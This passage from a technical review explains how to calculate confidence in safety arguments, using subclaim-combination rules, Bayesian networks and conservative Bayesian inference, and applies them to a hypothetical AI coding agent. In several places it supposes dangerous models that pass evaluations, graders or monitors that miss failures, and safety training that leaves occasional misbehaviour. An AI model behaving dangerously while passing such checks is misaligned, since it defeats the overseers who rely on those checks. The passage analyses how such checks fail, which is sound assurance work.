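Under either rule, every component needs about 99.3% confidence. The rules nearly agree because, when doubts are small, the product of the confidences is close to one minus the sum of the doubts. The developer can allow 5% doubt in total, or about 0.7% for each of the seven components. With 50 such components, the limit would be 0.1% each, and few people could honestly claim 99.9% confidence that a company will follow its own emergency protocol under pressure.

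These two rules also penalise thoroughness, because stating a previously unspoken assumption adds a component and lowers the calculated confidence even though the system has not changed. Bloomfield and Rushby had earlier suggested adjusting the result upward by hand, which Barrett and colleagues thought too subjective to reproduce. Bloomfield and Rushby now recommend both rules only for special cases or to flag weak subclaims. They object that the results are always low near the top of the argument and hardly depend on what the argument is.

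### When subclaims remove different doubts

The new rules are based on the observation that an argument can have several subclaims for different reasons. Logic treats them all alike and requires each to be true. To assess confidence, Bloomfield and Rushby ask how many of the ways the parent claim could be false are ruled out by each subclaim. They picture all those ways as an area. Each subclaim covers part of it, and the uncovered part is the remaining doubt.

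Their example is the claim that a program contains no unreachable code, such as leftover debugging routines that a fault might one day switch on. Testing gives 95% confidence in this and static analysis, which examines the program without running it, gives 90%. The patches overlap, and adding them would count the overlap twice, so

confidence = 0.95 + 0.90 − overlap

If the two methods are independent, static analysis covers 90% of what testing covered and 90% of everything else. The overlap is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, and confidence is 0.995. A quicker way to get the same result is to multiply the doubts, 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, and subtract from 1. Bloomfield and Rushby call this rule the product of doubts. For the three subclaims in the earlier example, it gives a confidence of 1 − 0.1 × 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.997.

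Multiplying doubts about a claim looks just like multiplying the miss rates of independent detectors. It requires that whatever would make one line of evidence misleading is unrelated to whatever would make the other misleading. The rule is most fragile when confidence is low. Two subclaims at 49% confidence give 74% if they are independent, but the true figure could be anything from 49% (complete overlap) to 98% (no overlap).

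If one subclaim covers everything that another covers, the smaller one adds nothing, and confidence in the parent is the larger of the two subclaims' confidences. This happens when a developer runs a long evaluation and then repeats half of its questions. Bloomfield and Rushby see little use for such arguments in themselves, but the rule gives a cautious answer when nobody can justify independence. For the three subclaims, it gives 0.9.

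Subclaims may also cover separate cases, such as different hazards. The combined confidence is then the average of the subclaims' confidences, weighted by each case's share of the total concern. Bloomfield and Rushby imagine that 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from another alone and 10% from everything else, including both at once. With confidences of 90%, 95% and 80%, the weighted average is 54 + 28.5 + 8 = 90.5%.

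The average applies only when exactly one of the cases occurs, because it comes from the law of total probability. The two hazards occurring together must therefore be a separate case. The average would suit a claim about a single task for the coding agent, which might involve either deleting files or sending data out. Over a million tasks, both hazards will occur, so a claim that the agent never causes serious harm needs every subclaim to hold. The rules from the previous subsection then apply, even if the hazards can be cleanly separated.

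| Rule | Confidence in the parent | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | 0.55 | All subclaims must hold; their relation is unknown |
| Product of confidences | 0.612 | All must hold; they are independent |
| Conditional chain | 0.761 | All must hold; each builds on the earlier ones |
| Plain average | 0.85 | Separate cases of equal weight |
| Weighted average (weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.865 | Separate cases of unequal weight |
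| Maximum | 0.9 | Each supports the whole claim; one covers all that the others cover |
| Product of doubts | 0.997 | Each supports the whole claim; the doubts are independent |

The same three inputs can leave anywhere from 0.3% to 45% doubt, a factor of 150. Much of that spread comes from how the subclaims support the main claim rather than from whether they are independent. If all three subclaims have to hold, the chance that they do is at most 0.8, however they are related. If each one supports the whole claim by itself, confidence is at least 0.9, again regardless of how they are related. An assessor should therefore establish what role the subclaims play before considering how they are correlated. Where the correlation is unknown, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest trying several rules and investigating further if the choice matters.

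### Doubts about the step itself

Each step of the argument may have a sideclaim, and Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the combined confidence by the confidence in that sideclaim. In the unreachable code example, the sideclaim is that testing and static analysis are different enough. With 90% confidence in that, the combined confidence falls from 99.5% to 89.5%.

This result is odd because testing alone had given 95%, so a second, favourable analysis has made the developer less confident. Bloomfield and Rushby take the result to mean that diversity adds little when the sideclaim is weak. But confidence drops because the multiplication treats the parent claim as certainly false whenever the sideclaim is false. If the two methods turn out to be alike, the developer still has the testing. Assuming that testing still justifies 95% confidence in that case, a fairer calculation is 0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1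 × 0.95, or about 99%.

In *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025) object to treating sideclaims and subclaims alike. They argue that if the justification for a step fails, nobody knows whether the conclusion is true, so its status should be "uncertain" regardless of whether the subclaims are true. They mention a numerical version that assigns the conclusion a probability of one half whenever the sideclaim is false. For the unreachable code, this would give 0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 94.5%. They advise against using this version because the one half would present ignorance as a measurement.

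The three answers, 89.5%, 94.5% and 99%, differ only because they rest on different assumptions about the parent claim when the sideclaim is false. Multiplying is the cautious choice, and it is appropriate where the argument fails entirely without the sideclaim. In other cases the assessor should estimate how much confidence in the parent claim would remain if the sideclaim were false.

Some doubts are too small or too scattered to attach to any one step, such as warnings from an analysis tool that a person has reviewed and dismissed. Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors ignore these doubts if even many of them together pose a negligible risk. Otherwise someone has to count them, because ten dismissed warnings may be acceptable when a hundred are not. An assessor can also assign a numerical confidence that the whole group will have no impact, and pass it up the argument like any other belief.

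### From an evaluation's miss rate to confidence

All of these rules need starting values, and this is where an evaluation's miss rate comes in. The miss rate, written P(pass | dangerous), has to be turned into the probability that a model is dangerous given that it has passed. Bayes' theorem does this, and is simplest in terms of odds:

odds that the model is safe after a pass = odds before × P(pass | safe) / P(pass | dangerous)

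The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Bloomfield and Rushby call its logarithm Good's measure, one of several measures they use to judge whether a piece of evidence can distinguish a true claim from a false one. A ratio of 1 means the evidence is worthless, because dangerous models pass as often as safe ones.

Suppose the developer of the coding agent starts with a 20% probability that the model is dangerous, so the odds that it is safe are 4 to 1. If 95% of safe models would pass and the miss rate is 10%, the likelihood ratio is 9.5. A pass then raises the odds to 38 to 1, which leaves a 1 in 39 probability that the model is dangerous.

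| Miss rate | Likelihood ratio | Doubt after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5 | 2.6% |
| 26% | 3.7 | 6.4% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 11.6% |
| 95% | 1 | 20% |

The 26% is the upper bound for a developer who built ten dangerous models and caught them all. That record supports at most a threefold or fourfold improvement in the odds.

The doubt that remains after a model passes an evaluation also depends on the doubt beforehand. A developer who began with 2% doubt would end with about 0.2% using the best evaluation in the table, and about 1% using one that misses half of all dangerous models. With either evaluation, the developer could report confidence of about 99% or higher. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore have assessors first use a measure like the likelihood ratio to decide whether the evidence is worth including, and only then use the resulting confidence in the higher levels of the argument.

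A second evaluation multiplies the odds again, but by a ratio that takes the first result into account. The miss rate in that ratio must be the rate among dangerous models that have already passed the first evaluation. Barrett and colleagues explain that another result supports a claim most when it would be surprising given the earlier result alone, but unsurprising if the claim is also true. Rerunning the same questions on the same model adds almost nothing, because its answers will probably match the earlier ones whether or not it is dangerous.

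### A network for software testing

Likelihood ratios become hard to work out by hand when one hidden problem affects several parts of an argument. A Bayesian belief network represents these dependencies with an arrow from each quantity to those that depend on it. Each quantity has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the quantities that point to it, and software updates the probabilities given the evidence.

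Bloomfield and Rushby work through an example about testing whether a program is correct. Everything starts from the specification, the document that sets out what the program should do. If it is wrong, the program is more likely to be wrong too. So is the test oracle, the part of the testing process that decides whether an output is right. Their tables contain these values, which they freely admit are "plucked from the air":

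| | If the specification is correct (99%) | If it is wrong (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Program is correct | 99% | 50% |
| Specification is easy to test | 95% | 20% |
| Oracle is correct, if the specification is easy to test | 99% | 2% |
| Oracle is correct, if it is hard to test | 70% | 1% |

With a correct oracle, a correct program always passes and a faulty one passes 5% of the time. With a bad oracle, a correct program passes half the time. The printed pass rate for a faulty program with a bad oracle is 30%, but reproducing the published results requires a rate of about 86%.

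In those results, a correct program passes 98.53% of the time and a faulty one 33.07%. The testing therefore misses about a third of faulty programs, yet confidence that the program is correct after a pass is 99.49%.

Most of that confidence predates the test. The prior probability that the program is correct is 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.5, or about 98.5%. A pass has a likelihood ratio of about 3, so it reduces the doubt from 1.5% to 0.5%. If the prior had been 50%, the same ratio would have raised the probability that the program is correct to 75%.

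The error in the printed table changes the doubt by a factor of more than two. With 30% instead of 86%, a faulty program would pass only 13.7% of the time, and confidence after a pass would be 99.79% rather than 99.49%. The doubt would then be 0.21% rather than 0.51%, a difference that is easy to miss when comparing the confidence figures. It is therefore safer to report the doubt and the prior alongside high confidence figures.

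The network also shows why the miss rate is so high. An oracle has about a 97% chance of being correct on average, but only 65% when the program is faulty, because a faulty program often comes from a faulty specification, which makes the oracle wrong too. An assessor who used the average would calculate a miss rate of about 8% instead of 33%. The grader in an AI evaluation could have the same weakness. If the developer has misunderstood what dangerous behaviour looks like, training may fail to remove it and the grader may fail to recognise it.

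Even after a failed test, the program has a 59.21% probability of being correct, because a bad oracle rejects half of all correct programs and nearly all programs are correct to begin with.

Checking the oracle directly would be difficult, so Bloomfield and Rushby add a check on the specification and allow testing only if it is easy to test.

| | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
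| Faulty program passes | 33.07% | 13.33% |
| Correct program passes | 98.53% | 99.45% |
| Program is correct, after a pass | 99.49% | 99.85% |
| Program is correct, after a failure | 59.21% | 36.33% |

The check cuts the doubt after a pass from 0.51% to 0.15% without extra tests. Most of the reduction comes from better oracles, and a little comes from the fact that easily tested specifications are more often correct. Since the inputs are invented, the percentages don't measure doubt about real software. The advice about where to focus effort could still apply, and an assessor can test it by varying the inputs to see whether the oracle remains the weak point.

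### Two lines of evidence with a shared weakness

Safety engineers have long used arguments with two "legs", such as testing and a formal proof, in the hope that one will still support the claim if the other fails. Littlewood and Wright modelled such arguments with a Bayesian network in *The use of multi-legged arguments to increase confidence...* (2007). In a plausible example, adding a proof to an argument from testing reduced the doubt to a third. But they found that adding a second leg can leave less confidence than the first leg alone, even when the second leg's evidence is entirely favourable.

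A small calculation shows how that can happen. Suppose two evaluations of the coding agent use the same automatic grader, which has a 10% chance of being broken, in which case every model passes. The model has an 80% prior probability of being safe. With a working grader, the evaluations behave as follows, independently of each other:

| With a working grader | Safe model passes | Dangerous model passes |
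|---|---|---|
| First evaluation | 95% | 10% |
| Second evaluation | 30% | 5% |

The second evaluation fails most safe models, but a pass is still evidence of safety. That pass alone would raise confidence from 80% to 91%, while a pass on the first evaluation alone raises it to 95.3%. After a pass on both, confidence is 93.2%, lower than after a pass on the first alone.

The reason is that even a safe model would probably have failed the second evaluation if the grader worked, so the clean result suggests that the grader is broken. The probability that it is broken rises from 12% after the first pass to 33% after the second, and a broken grader would make the first pass worthless too. Treating the two results as independent and multiplying their likelihood ratios would give 98.1%.

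Bloomfield and Rushby's rules for combining subclaims can't produce a result like this, because none of them lets favourable evidence for one subclaim reduce confidence in another. When two pieces of evidence rely on the same grader, test data or theory of how a model might deceive, the assessor needs to include that shared element as a separate quantity.

### Can software build the network from the argument?

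Building a Bayesian network by hand takes skill, and two assessors may build different ones. A structured argument already looks like a network, with claims joined by lines, so several researchers have proposed rules for converting structured arguments into Bayesian networks.

In *Towards Measurement of Confidence in Safety Cases*, Denney, Pai and Habli examined the claim that the autopilot of an experimental unmanned aircraft at NASA correctly calculates the angle at which the wing meets the air. Support for the claim came from sensor datasheets, wind tunnel data, an expert review of the formula and a proof that the program implements the specification. They gave every node of the Bayesian network five levels, from very low to very high confidence, and set the expected level of each claim to a weighted average of the nodes that support it. They described building the network from the argument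 as "potentially automatable".

Confidence that the calculation is correct was the equally weighted average of confidence in the specification and confidence in the proof. If the reviewers found that the formula was certainly wrong, 90% confidence in the proof would still leave confidence in the calculation at around 45%. It should be zero, because a faithful implementation of a wrong formula is also wrong.

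Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina (2021), in *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases*, avoid this by building networks in which a conclusion counts as true only if all of its premises are true and the rule of inference is sound. They set its probability to zero in every other case, even though a conclusion can be true by luck when a premise is false. Because this leaves out some probability, they present the result as a lower limit on belief. Experts also don't have to answer questions that hardly anyone could, such as how likely a system is to be safe given that one particular premise about it is false.

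Their example concerns a system with two hazards. They put belief in the evidence from review, testing and formal verification at 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99, and belief in each of four supporting claims about tools and staff at 0.99. The network returns 0.81, the product of the seven numbers. The method assumes that the premises are independent once the evidence is known. Without that assumption, the guaranteed minimum is one minus the sum of the doubts, or 0.80, so the assumption makes very little difference in this case.

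Bloomfield and Rushby reject automatic conversion of structured arguments into Bayesian networks. They argue that a network is mainly useful for representing dependencies between subclaims, and that a person has to supply these in "a creative act" because a structured argument doesn't record them. In their example of a tested program, the argument has separate branches for the specification, the oracle and the test results, but the diagram doesn't show that a bad specification makes the oracle unreliable. A network copied from that diagram would omit the dependency that makes the miss rate 33%.

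Nešić and colleagues' recipe is still useful because two people who apply it to the same argument with the same inputs will get the same answer. But it is a way of organising the product rule, and someone still has to look for shared causes. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend their simple rules as the default and hand-built networks only for steps with complicated dependencies. They suggest that drawing the network is a good way to find those steps.

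### Networks that model harm

Researchers have also used these networks to estimate how much harm an AI system might cause, which gives a safety argument something numerical to claim. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a method that the organisation SaferAI developed mainly on cyberattacks. Each model follows one scenario, with a particular kind of attacker, target and method of attack. Established lists of these gave 560 combinations, from which the researchers selected a few representative ones. For each scenario, the yearly damage is

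number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

The network calculates the probability that the attacker succeeds. It multiplies the probabilities of the steps when the attacker must complete all of them, such as getting into a system and then running malicious code. When any one of several routes is enough, such as tricking an employee or exploiting a software flaw, it multiplies the probabilities of failure and subtracts the result from one. These are again the product of confidences and the product of doubts, applied to the attacker's success. A separate rule covers routes that exclude each other, as when an attacker who smuggles data out on a memory stick can't risk sending it over the network too.

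Murray and colleagues first estimate all the quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI. They then ask experts how each would change if attackers had a model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. This lets them translate a new model's benchmark score into a change in expected damage. Experts give a best guess and a range for each quantity, and a computer repeatedly draws values from these ranges to produce a distribution of yearly damage. Each draw uses a single expert's estimates, so if one expert is pessimistic about several steps, those pessimistic estimates are used together. The result supports claims of the form "there is an *X*% chance that damage exceeds *Y* dollars a year".

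Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty of reaching high confidence partly applies to their method too, but think that ranges and repeated draws make confident top-level claims possible. They have a point, because a claim with a wide range is weaker and so easier to be confident in. However, the draws reflect only the experts' uncertainty about the numbers. Every draw uses the same network, so if the network omits a route to harm, the distribution won't widen to reflect the omission.

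When probabilities are multiplied, each extra component in a safety argument lowers confidence in safety, whereas each extra step in an attack scenario lowers the estimated chance of harm. An attack model with too many steps therefore understates the risk. Murray and colleagues guard against this by leaving out steps that an attacker doesn't strictly need and steps that would count the same obstacle twice.

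Shared causes matter just as much, because multiplying average probabilities ignores them. Suppose an attack has five steps, and attackers succeed at each with an average probability of 60%. Multiplying the five probabilities gives about an 8% chance that the whole attack succeeds. If half of the attackers are skilled and succeed at each step 90% of the time, while the other half succeed 30% of the time, each step still averages 60%, but the overall chance is about 30%. Murray and colleagues reduce this problem by modelling each type of attacker separately and by asking for the probability of each step given that the earlier ones succeeded.

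The models also don't link the number of attackers to the chance of success, although easier attacks would presumably attract more people. Murray and colleagues warn that their estimates of average damage probably understate the risk where a few extreme events cause most of the harm. They also set the probability of success by any route outside the model to zero, which lowers the estimate of danger. Nešić and colleagues also used zeros where they had no estimate, but those zeros can only lower confidence that a system is safe.

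## Claiming only what partial beliefs guarantee

A Bayesian network needs a probability in every cell of every table, and assessors often have to invent some of them. With conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), they state only the one or two beliefs they can defend. Its developers include Bev Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini, Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield, Andrey Povyakalo, Xingyu Zhao and Kizito Salako, all of whom have worked at the Centre for Software Reliability at City, University of London.

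Suppose an expert has to judge the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a reactor's shutdown software. To state their beliefs completely, the expert would have to give a probability for every range of values between 0 and 1, which hardly anyone can do. But the expert may be able to say, from how the developers worked and how their earlier systems performed, "I'm 99% confident that the pfd is below 0.0005." Infinitely many complete sets of beliefs are consistent with this statement. The assessor finds the one that gives the worst answer to the question at hand and reports that answer.

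### The claim is never smaller than the doubt

Engineers have long gathered enough evidence to be highly confident of a strong claim, such as a probability of failure on demand (pfd) below 0.0001, and then treated a weaker claim, such as a pfd below 0.001, as certain. This informal shortcut came up during the licensing of the Sizewell B reactor. In 2011 Bishop and colleagues worked out when it is justified.

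Suppose an expert has confidence 1 − *x* that the pfd is at most *y*. In the worst case, the pfd is exactly *y* if the expert is right and 1 if the expert is wrong. The probability that the system fails on the next demand is therefore at most

*y*(1 − *x*) + 1 × *x* = *x* + *y* − *xy*

The expert can use this figure in a larger safety argument as if it were the true pfd. More detail from the expert about these beliefs could only lower the figure.

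The figure is always larger than the doubt *x*, however small *y* is. To claim a bound of 0.001 from a belief in a bound of 0.0001, the expert needs 99.91% confidence in that belief. A developer who is 95% confident that the coding agent causes serious harm in fewer than one in a million tasks can claim only that the chance of harm on the next task is at most about 5%. Replacing "one in a million" with "one in a billion" barely changes this, because in the worst case harm occurs on every task if the developer is wrong.

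Bishop and colleagues warn against applying this figure to a long run of demands. With 99% confidence in a pfd below 0.0005, the bound is about 0.0105. If each of 1,000 demands carried a separate 0.0105 risk, the system would have a 0.003% chance of surviving them all. The worst-case chance of survival is actually about 60% (0.99 × 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰). The doubt is about a single system, which is either bad on all 1,000 demands or good on all of them, so counting it again for each demand is far too pessimistic.

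### What failure-free operation adds

Bishop and colleagues consider the bound too conservative to be useful until the system has run for a while without failing. Even a short run helps a great deal, because it rules out a system that always fails. After *n* failure-free demands, the worst case puts the doubt at a pfd of roughly *y* + 1/*n*. Such a system is bad enough to raise the average but still had a fair chance of passing. When *x* is small, the claim then exceeds *y* by only about *x*/(2.7*n*).

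For an expert with 99% confidence in a pfd below 0.0005, the claim falls from 0.0105 with no evidence to 0.00057 after 50 failure-free demands. It never falls below 0.0005, however long the system runs, because the expert's statement allows a good system to have a pfd of exactly 0.0005.

The coding agent's developer would need about 19,000 harmless tasks to bring the claim down from 5% to two in a million. Without a prior belief, it took about three million tasks to reach 95% confidence that the agent causes harm at most once in a million tasks. The developer needs far fewer tasks almost entirely because of its prior belief, which the 19,000 tasks barely test. An agent that caused harm once in 100,000 tasks would have an 83% chance of completing all 19,000 without causing any.

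Assessors who want to start without such a belief often assume that every pfd from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, calculate that under this assumption 4,602 failure-free demands give 99% confidence in a pfd below 0.001. The classical method, which uses no prior, gives 4,603. Littlewood and Wright add that treating 99% confidence as near certainty would be dangerous, since the remaining 1% covers every pfd from 0.001 to 1.

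Under the *x* + *y* − *xy* bound, someone who hears only "99% confident in 0.001" can claim a probability of failure no lower than 0.011, mostly because of the 1% doubt. Someone with the full calculation can put the chance of failure on the next demand at 1 in 4,604, or about 0.0002. Reducing the same test results to one claim and one confidence level therefore makes the claim about 50 times weaker. Assessors who have the test results should use them to update their prior beliefs directly, without this intermediate summary.

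### A chance that the system is perfect

Bishop and colleagues remove the floor at *y* by letting the expert state one more belief, the probability that the system is perfect, meaning that it will never fail in its intended environment. The table shows what the expert can claim when this probability is part of the same 99% confidence in a pfd below 0.0005, or 500 failures per million demands.

| Failure-free demands | No stated chance of perfection | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
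|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,495 per million | 10,445 | 10,245 | 10,045 |
| 10 | 852 | 802 | 599 | 398 |
| 50 | 573 | 521 | 318 | 118 |
| 100 | 537 | 484 | 278 | 80 |
| 1,000 | 504 | 423 | 189 | 32 |

The floor disappears because a perfect system passes every test, while a system with a pfd of 0.0005 has a 61% chance of passing 1,000 tests and less than a 1% chance of passing 10,000. As the system passes more tests, perfection becomes the most likely explanation, and the claimed pfd falls towards zero.

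A probability that a system is perfect may be easier to defend than a tiny probability of failure on demand (pfd), because an expert can argue that the system is so simple, and so thoroughly verified, that its designers may have got it completely right. It is also more useful for systems that must work for a long time. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015), in *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, point out that 99% confidence of surviving 100 demands requires a pfd of about one in 10,000, and the same confidence of surviving 10,000 demands requires about one in a million. Being 99% confident that the system is perfect gives at least 99% confidence that it will survive any number of demands. A probability of perfection also helps in assessing systems that pair a complex channel with a simple, possibly perfect one.

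*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, 2014) uses this idea to explain how development standards can support a claim about failure rates. More thorough assurance raises confidence that the software has no faults, and a conservative calculation turns that confidence into a prediction of failure-free operation. Rushby proposed testing the theory by experiment. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the manifesto for Bloomfield and Rushby's method, recommends the same calculation for estimating long-run survival.

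A few simple detectors for AI might be perfect, such as a rule that blocks one exact command. A language model that already misses 10% of dangerous actions cannot be perfect, so a claim about it still has a floor.

In the worst case, testing can do little to confirm that a system is perfect. An expert who gives a 50% chance of perfection also allows for the possibility that the system is almost perfect, with a probability of failure on demand just above zero, and such a system passes as many tests as a perfect one. After 1,000 failure-free demands, confidence in perfection may have risen only from 50% to 50.2%. Zhao and colleagues found their worst-case result too conservative to be of practical interest. They suggest that assessors rule out any sets of beliefs that are consistent with their statements but that they find unreasonable. Assessors must do this before seeing the test results,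 or they would be changing their beliefs to get a better answer.

### Failures that nobody notices

All these figures assume that someone or something notices every failure. Suppose instead that a system fails with probability *p* on each demand, and that each failure is noticed with probability *d*, independently of the others. A noticed failure then has probability *dp*, so

P(no noticed failure in *n* demands) = (1 − *dp*)ⁿ

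The tests therefore put an upper limit on *dp*, which the assessor has to divide by *d* to get a limit on *p*. If the monitor checking for failures misses 10% of them, *d* is 0.9, and 99% confidence in a pfd below 0.001 takes about 5,100 demands instead of 4,603. If it detects only half of the failures, it takes about 9,200. The assessor has to measure *d* separately, because a reliable system with a good check and an unreliable system with a poor one may have the same value of *dp* and so can't be distinguished by the test results.

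Extra testing compensates for a weak check only if the check has some chance of detecting each failure. If *d* is zero, the formula gives 1 for every value of *p*. A terrible system is then as likely as a good one to produce a clean record, so the tests do not reduce the doubt.

An assessor will rarely know that a check is blind, but may suspect it. Take the expert with 99% confidence in a pfd below 0.0005, and add a 10% chance that the check never notices this system's failures, whatever its pfd. The worst-case claim becomes:

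| Demands with no noticed failure | Claim if the check is perfect | Claim with a 10% chance that it is blind |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0105 | 0.0105 |
| 50 | 0.0006 | 0.0016 |
| 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.0021 |
| 10,000 | 0.0005 | 0.0099 |

As failure-free tests accumulate, the claim improves at first and then gets worse. Even a system with a pfd of 0.0005 should fail about five times in 10,000 demands, so a record with no failures suggests that the check cannot detect them. In that case, the tests provide no evidence of the system's reliability. With still more failure-free testing, the claim returns to its starting value of 0.0105.

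This is a practical problem because nobody can review thousands of tests by hand. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) notes that large-scale testing needs an automated check and that building every requirement into that check may be difficult. Automated checks can themselves be tested. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes eight tests for the automatic graders in AI agent benchmarks. When seven classes of defect were planted, one at a time, in the graders for two areas of an existing benchmark and one synthetic area, the tests detected every class in all three. As with planted deception, this result shows only that the tests can find the kinds of defect somebody thought to plant.

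### When the tests are not independent

Clean records can also mislead because the tests resemble one another. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) treats two quantities as unknown, the probability of failure on demand (pfd) and the probability that a failure on one demand is followed by a failure on the next. If the tests are independent, the two are equal. If the second probability is 1, the outcome of the first test decides all the others. A system with a pfd of one in 10,000 then has a 99.99% chance of passing every test, whether there are ten or ten million.

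Salako and Zhao considered a hypothetical assessor who is 5% confident that outcomes are positively correlated, meaning that successes and failures tend to come in runs. Under the usual assumption of independence, confidence in the pfd target climbs towards certainty as the clean record grows. Without that assumption, worst-case confidence rises at first but then falls towards zero, for the same reason as in the blind check example. They mention that a bad system could produce a clean record because the tests happen to be too easy or because a check lets failures go undetected.

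Some prior belief in perfection prevents the collapse. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, also from 2022, Salako and Zhao show that confidence then keeps rising but levels off below certainty. With a 70% prior belief in perfection and a 5% belief in positive correlation, it would level off at about 93%. More tests of the same sort can't raise confidence past that limit, so the assessor needs other evidence, such as an audit of the test cases.

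A failure during testing can help if the system then succeeds for a very long time. The failure shows that the check works at least some of the time and that the outcomes are not all tied together, which makes the later successes more believable. Confidence can then approach 100%, although this takes much more testing. This works only if the assessor began with enough confidence in the system. If the assessor's belief in positive correlation is at least as strong as their belief that the system meets its engineering goal, one isolated failure leaves worst-case confidence at zero permanently.

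### Self-driving cars and replacement systems

The prior belief can outweigh millions of miles of evidence. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) asked how far self-driving cars must travel without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that they are at least as safe as human drivers, whose rate was about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. A RAND Corporation study had used classical statistics to arrive at 275 million miles.

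Zhao and colleagues assume that the manufacturer aims for a rate *ε* that is 100 times lower than the human rate *p*, and that the assessor has prior confidence *θ* that the cars achieve it. In the worst case, good cars only just meet the goal and bad cars are only just worse than human drivers, which makes them as hard as possible to tell apart. For 95% confidence, the odds that the cars are good must reach 19 to 1. The number of miles required is therefore about

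*n* = ln(19 × (1 − *θ*) / *θ*) / (*p* − *ε*)

| Prior confidence that the cars meet the goal | Fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 10% | 476 million |

An assessor who starts at 50% ends up very close to the RAND figure, so the conservative method isn't always more demanding. It becomes more demanding as the claim approaches the manufacturer's goal, and no number of miles can support a claim stricter than that goal. Even 69 million miles was a long way off at the time. Waymo, the robotaxi company, had driven just over 20 million autonomous miles, according to Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*.

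Companies often replace a system with one they believe to be better, and want to reuse the old system's record. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, start with an old system whose pfd is known to be *p*ₐ and an assessor who has confidence *c* that the new system is no worse. The new system's chance of failing on the next demand is then at most

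1 − (1 − *p*ₐ)*c*

The formula *x* + *y* − *xy* applies here too, where *x* is the doubt about the improvement and *y* is *p*ₐ. If the developer is 95% sure that a new version of the coding agent is no worse than the old one, it can't claim a figure below 5% for the new version until that version has a record of its own.

Littlewood and colleagues also found that, even when assessors are certain of the improvement, using their beliefs about the old system as the starting point for the new one gives optimistic results after testing, although it seems cautious. Suppose the old system had a 90% chance of having a pfd of 0.0005 and a 10% chance of failing every time. Fifty successful tests would rule out the bad case. But if the improved system fails only once in 50 demands in the bad case, it could easily pass the same 50 tests. Its chance of failing on the next demand would then be about 0.0013,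 not the 0.0005 estimated from beliefs about the old system. Safety training that removes a model's blatant misbehaviour but leaves occasional misbehaviour could have the same effect on an evaluation.

### After a failure

When a safety-critical system fails a test, developers usually fix the fault and start the same test again. Littlewood and Wright argue that this is less strict than it looks, since any system will eventually pass if it is retested often enough. They prefer to assume that the repair made no difference and to count all the demands so far. With one failure, 99% confidence in a probability of failure on demand below 0.001 takes 6,635 demands in total, compared with 4,602 with no failures. A system that fails on its 1,000th demand must therefore complete another 5,635 without failing.

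Those totals assume that every pfd is equally likely beforehand. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives a general worst-case solution that covers tests with failures. In its main comparison, two assessors aim to show a 99% chance of surviving the next 46 demands. One assumes that all pfds are equally likely. The other keeps only the probabilities that this assumption gives to three ranges of pfd: below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000.

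| Failures during testing | Total demands if all pfds are equally likely | Total demands in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 9 | 46,239 | 245,460 |

The worst case requires ten times as much testing as the assumption of equal likelihood when there are no failures, and more than five times as much when there are nine. Assuming equal likelihood places most of the doubt on terrible systems, which a few tests would expose, while the three probabilities allow all of it to be placed on systems just good enough to pass.

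With fewer stated beliefs, a single failure can reduce the guaranteed chance of future success to zero, even after a million successes. Suppose the assessor has stated only how likely the pfd is to be below one bound. In the worst case, every system below that bound is perfect, so the failure rules them all out. The remaining systems are above the bound, and the assessor's stated belief allows them to be ones that fail almost every time. Salako and Muhammad call it "misguided" to complain that this is too conservative, because the result shows what the assessor's beliefs don't rule out. The assessor can avoid this result with evidence that the system is very reliable but not perfect.

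More detailed records can also reduce confidence, as Salako and Muhammad (2026) show in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. Their example is a monitor that can interrupt a self-driving car and can make two kinds of error, misses and false alarms. The assessor has stated only that the total error rate can't be below some tiny number. If the log records one error without giving its type, enough further successes restore 95% confidence. If the log identifies the error as a false alarm, worst-case confidence drops to zero permanently, because the assessor's beliefs allow for the possibility that good monitors never raise false alarms.

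An assessor who discards the error types may therefore mistake an optimistic analysis for a cautious one. Evidence that a good monitor can make both kinds of error would fix this. Salako and Muhammad also assume that reviewers can tell which decisions were wrong. They acknowledge that this is difficult after an intervention, since a safe outcome doesn't prove that the car needed to brake, but their model leaves out uncertainty about these judgments.

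### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

Critics can fairly object that these bounds rest on beliefs no expert holds, such as that a shutdown system either has a pfd of exactly 0.0005 or fails every time. Bishop and colleagues concede that the floor at *y* is too conservative to represent what a real expert believes after a long run of successes.

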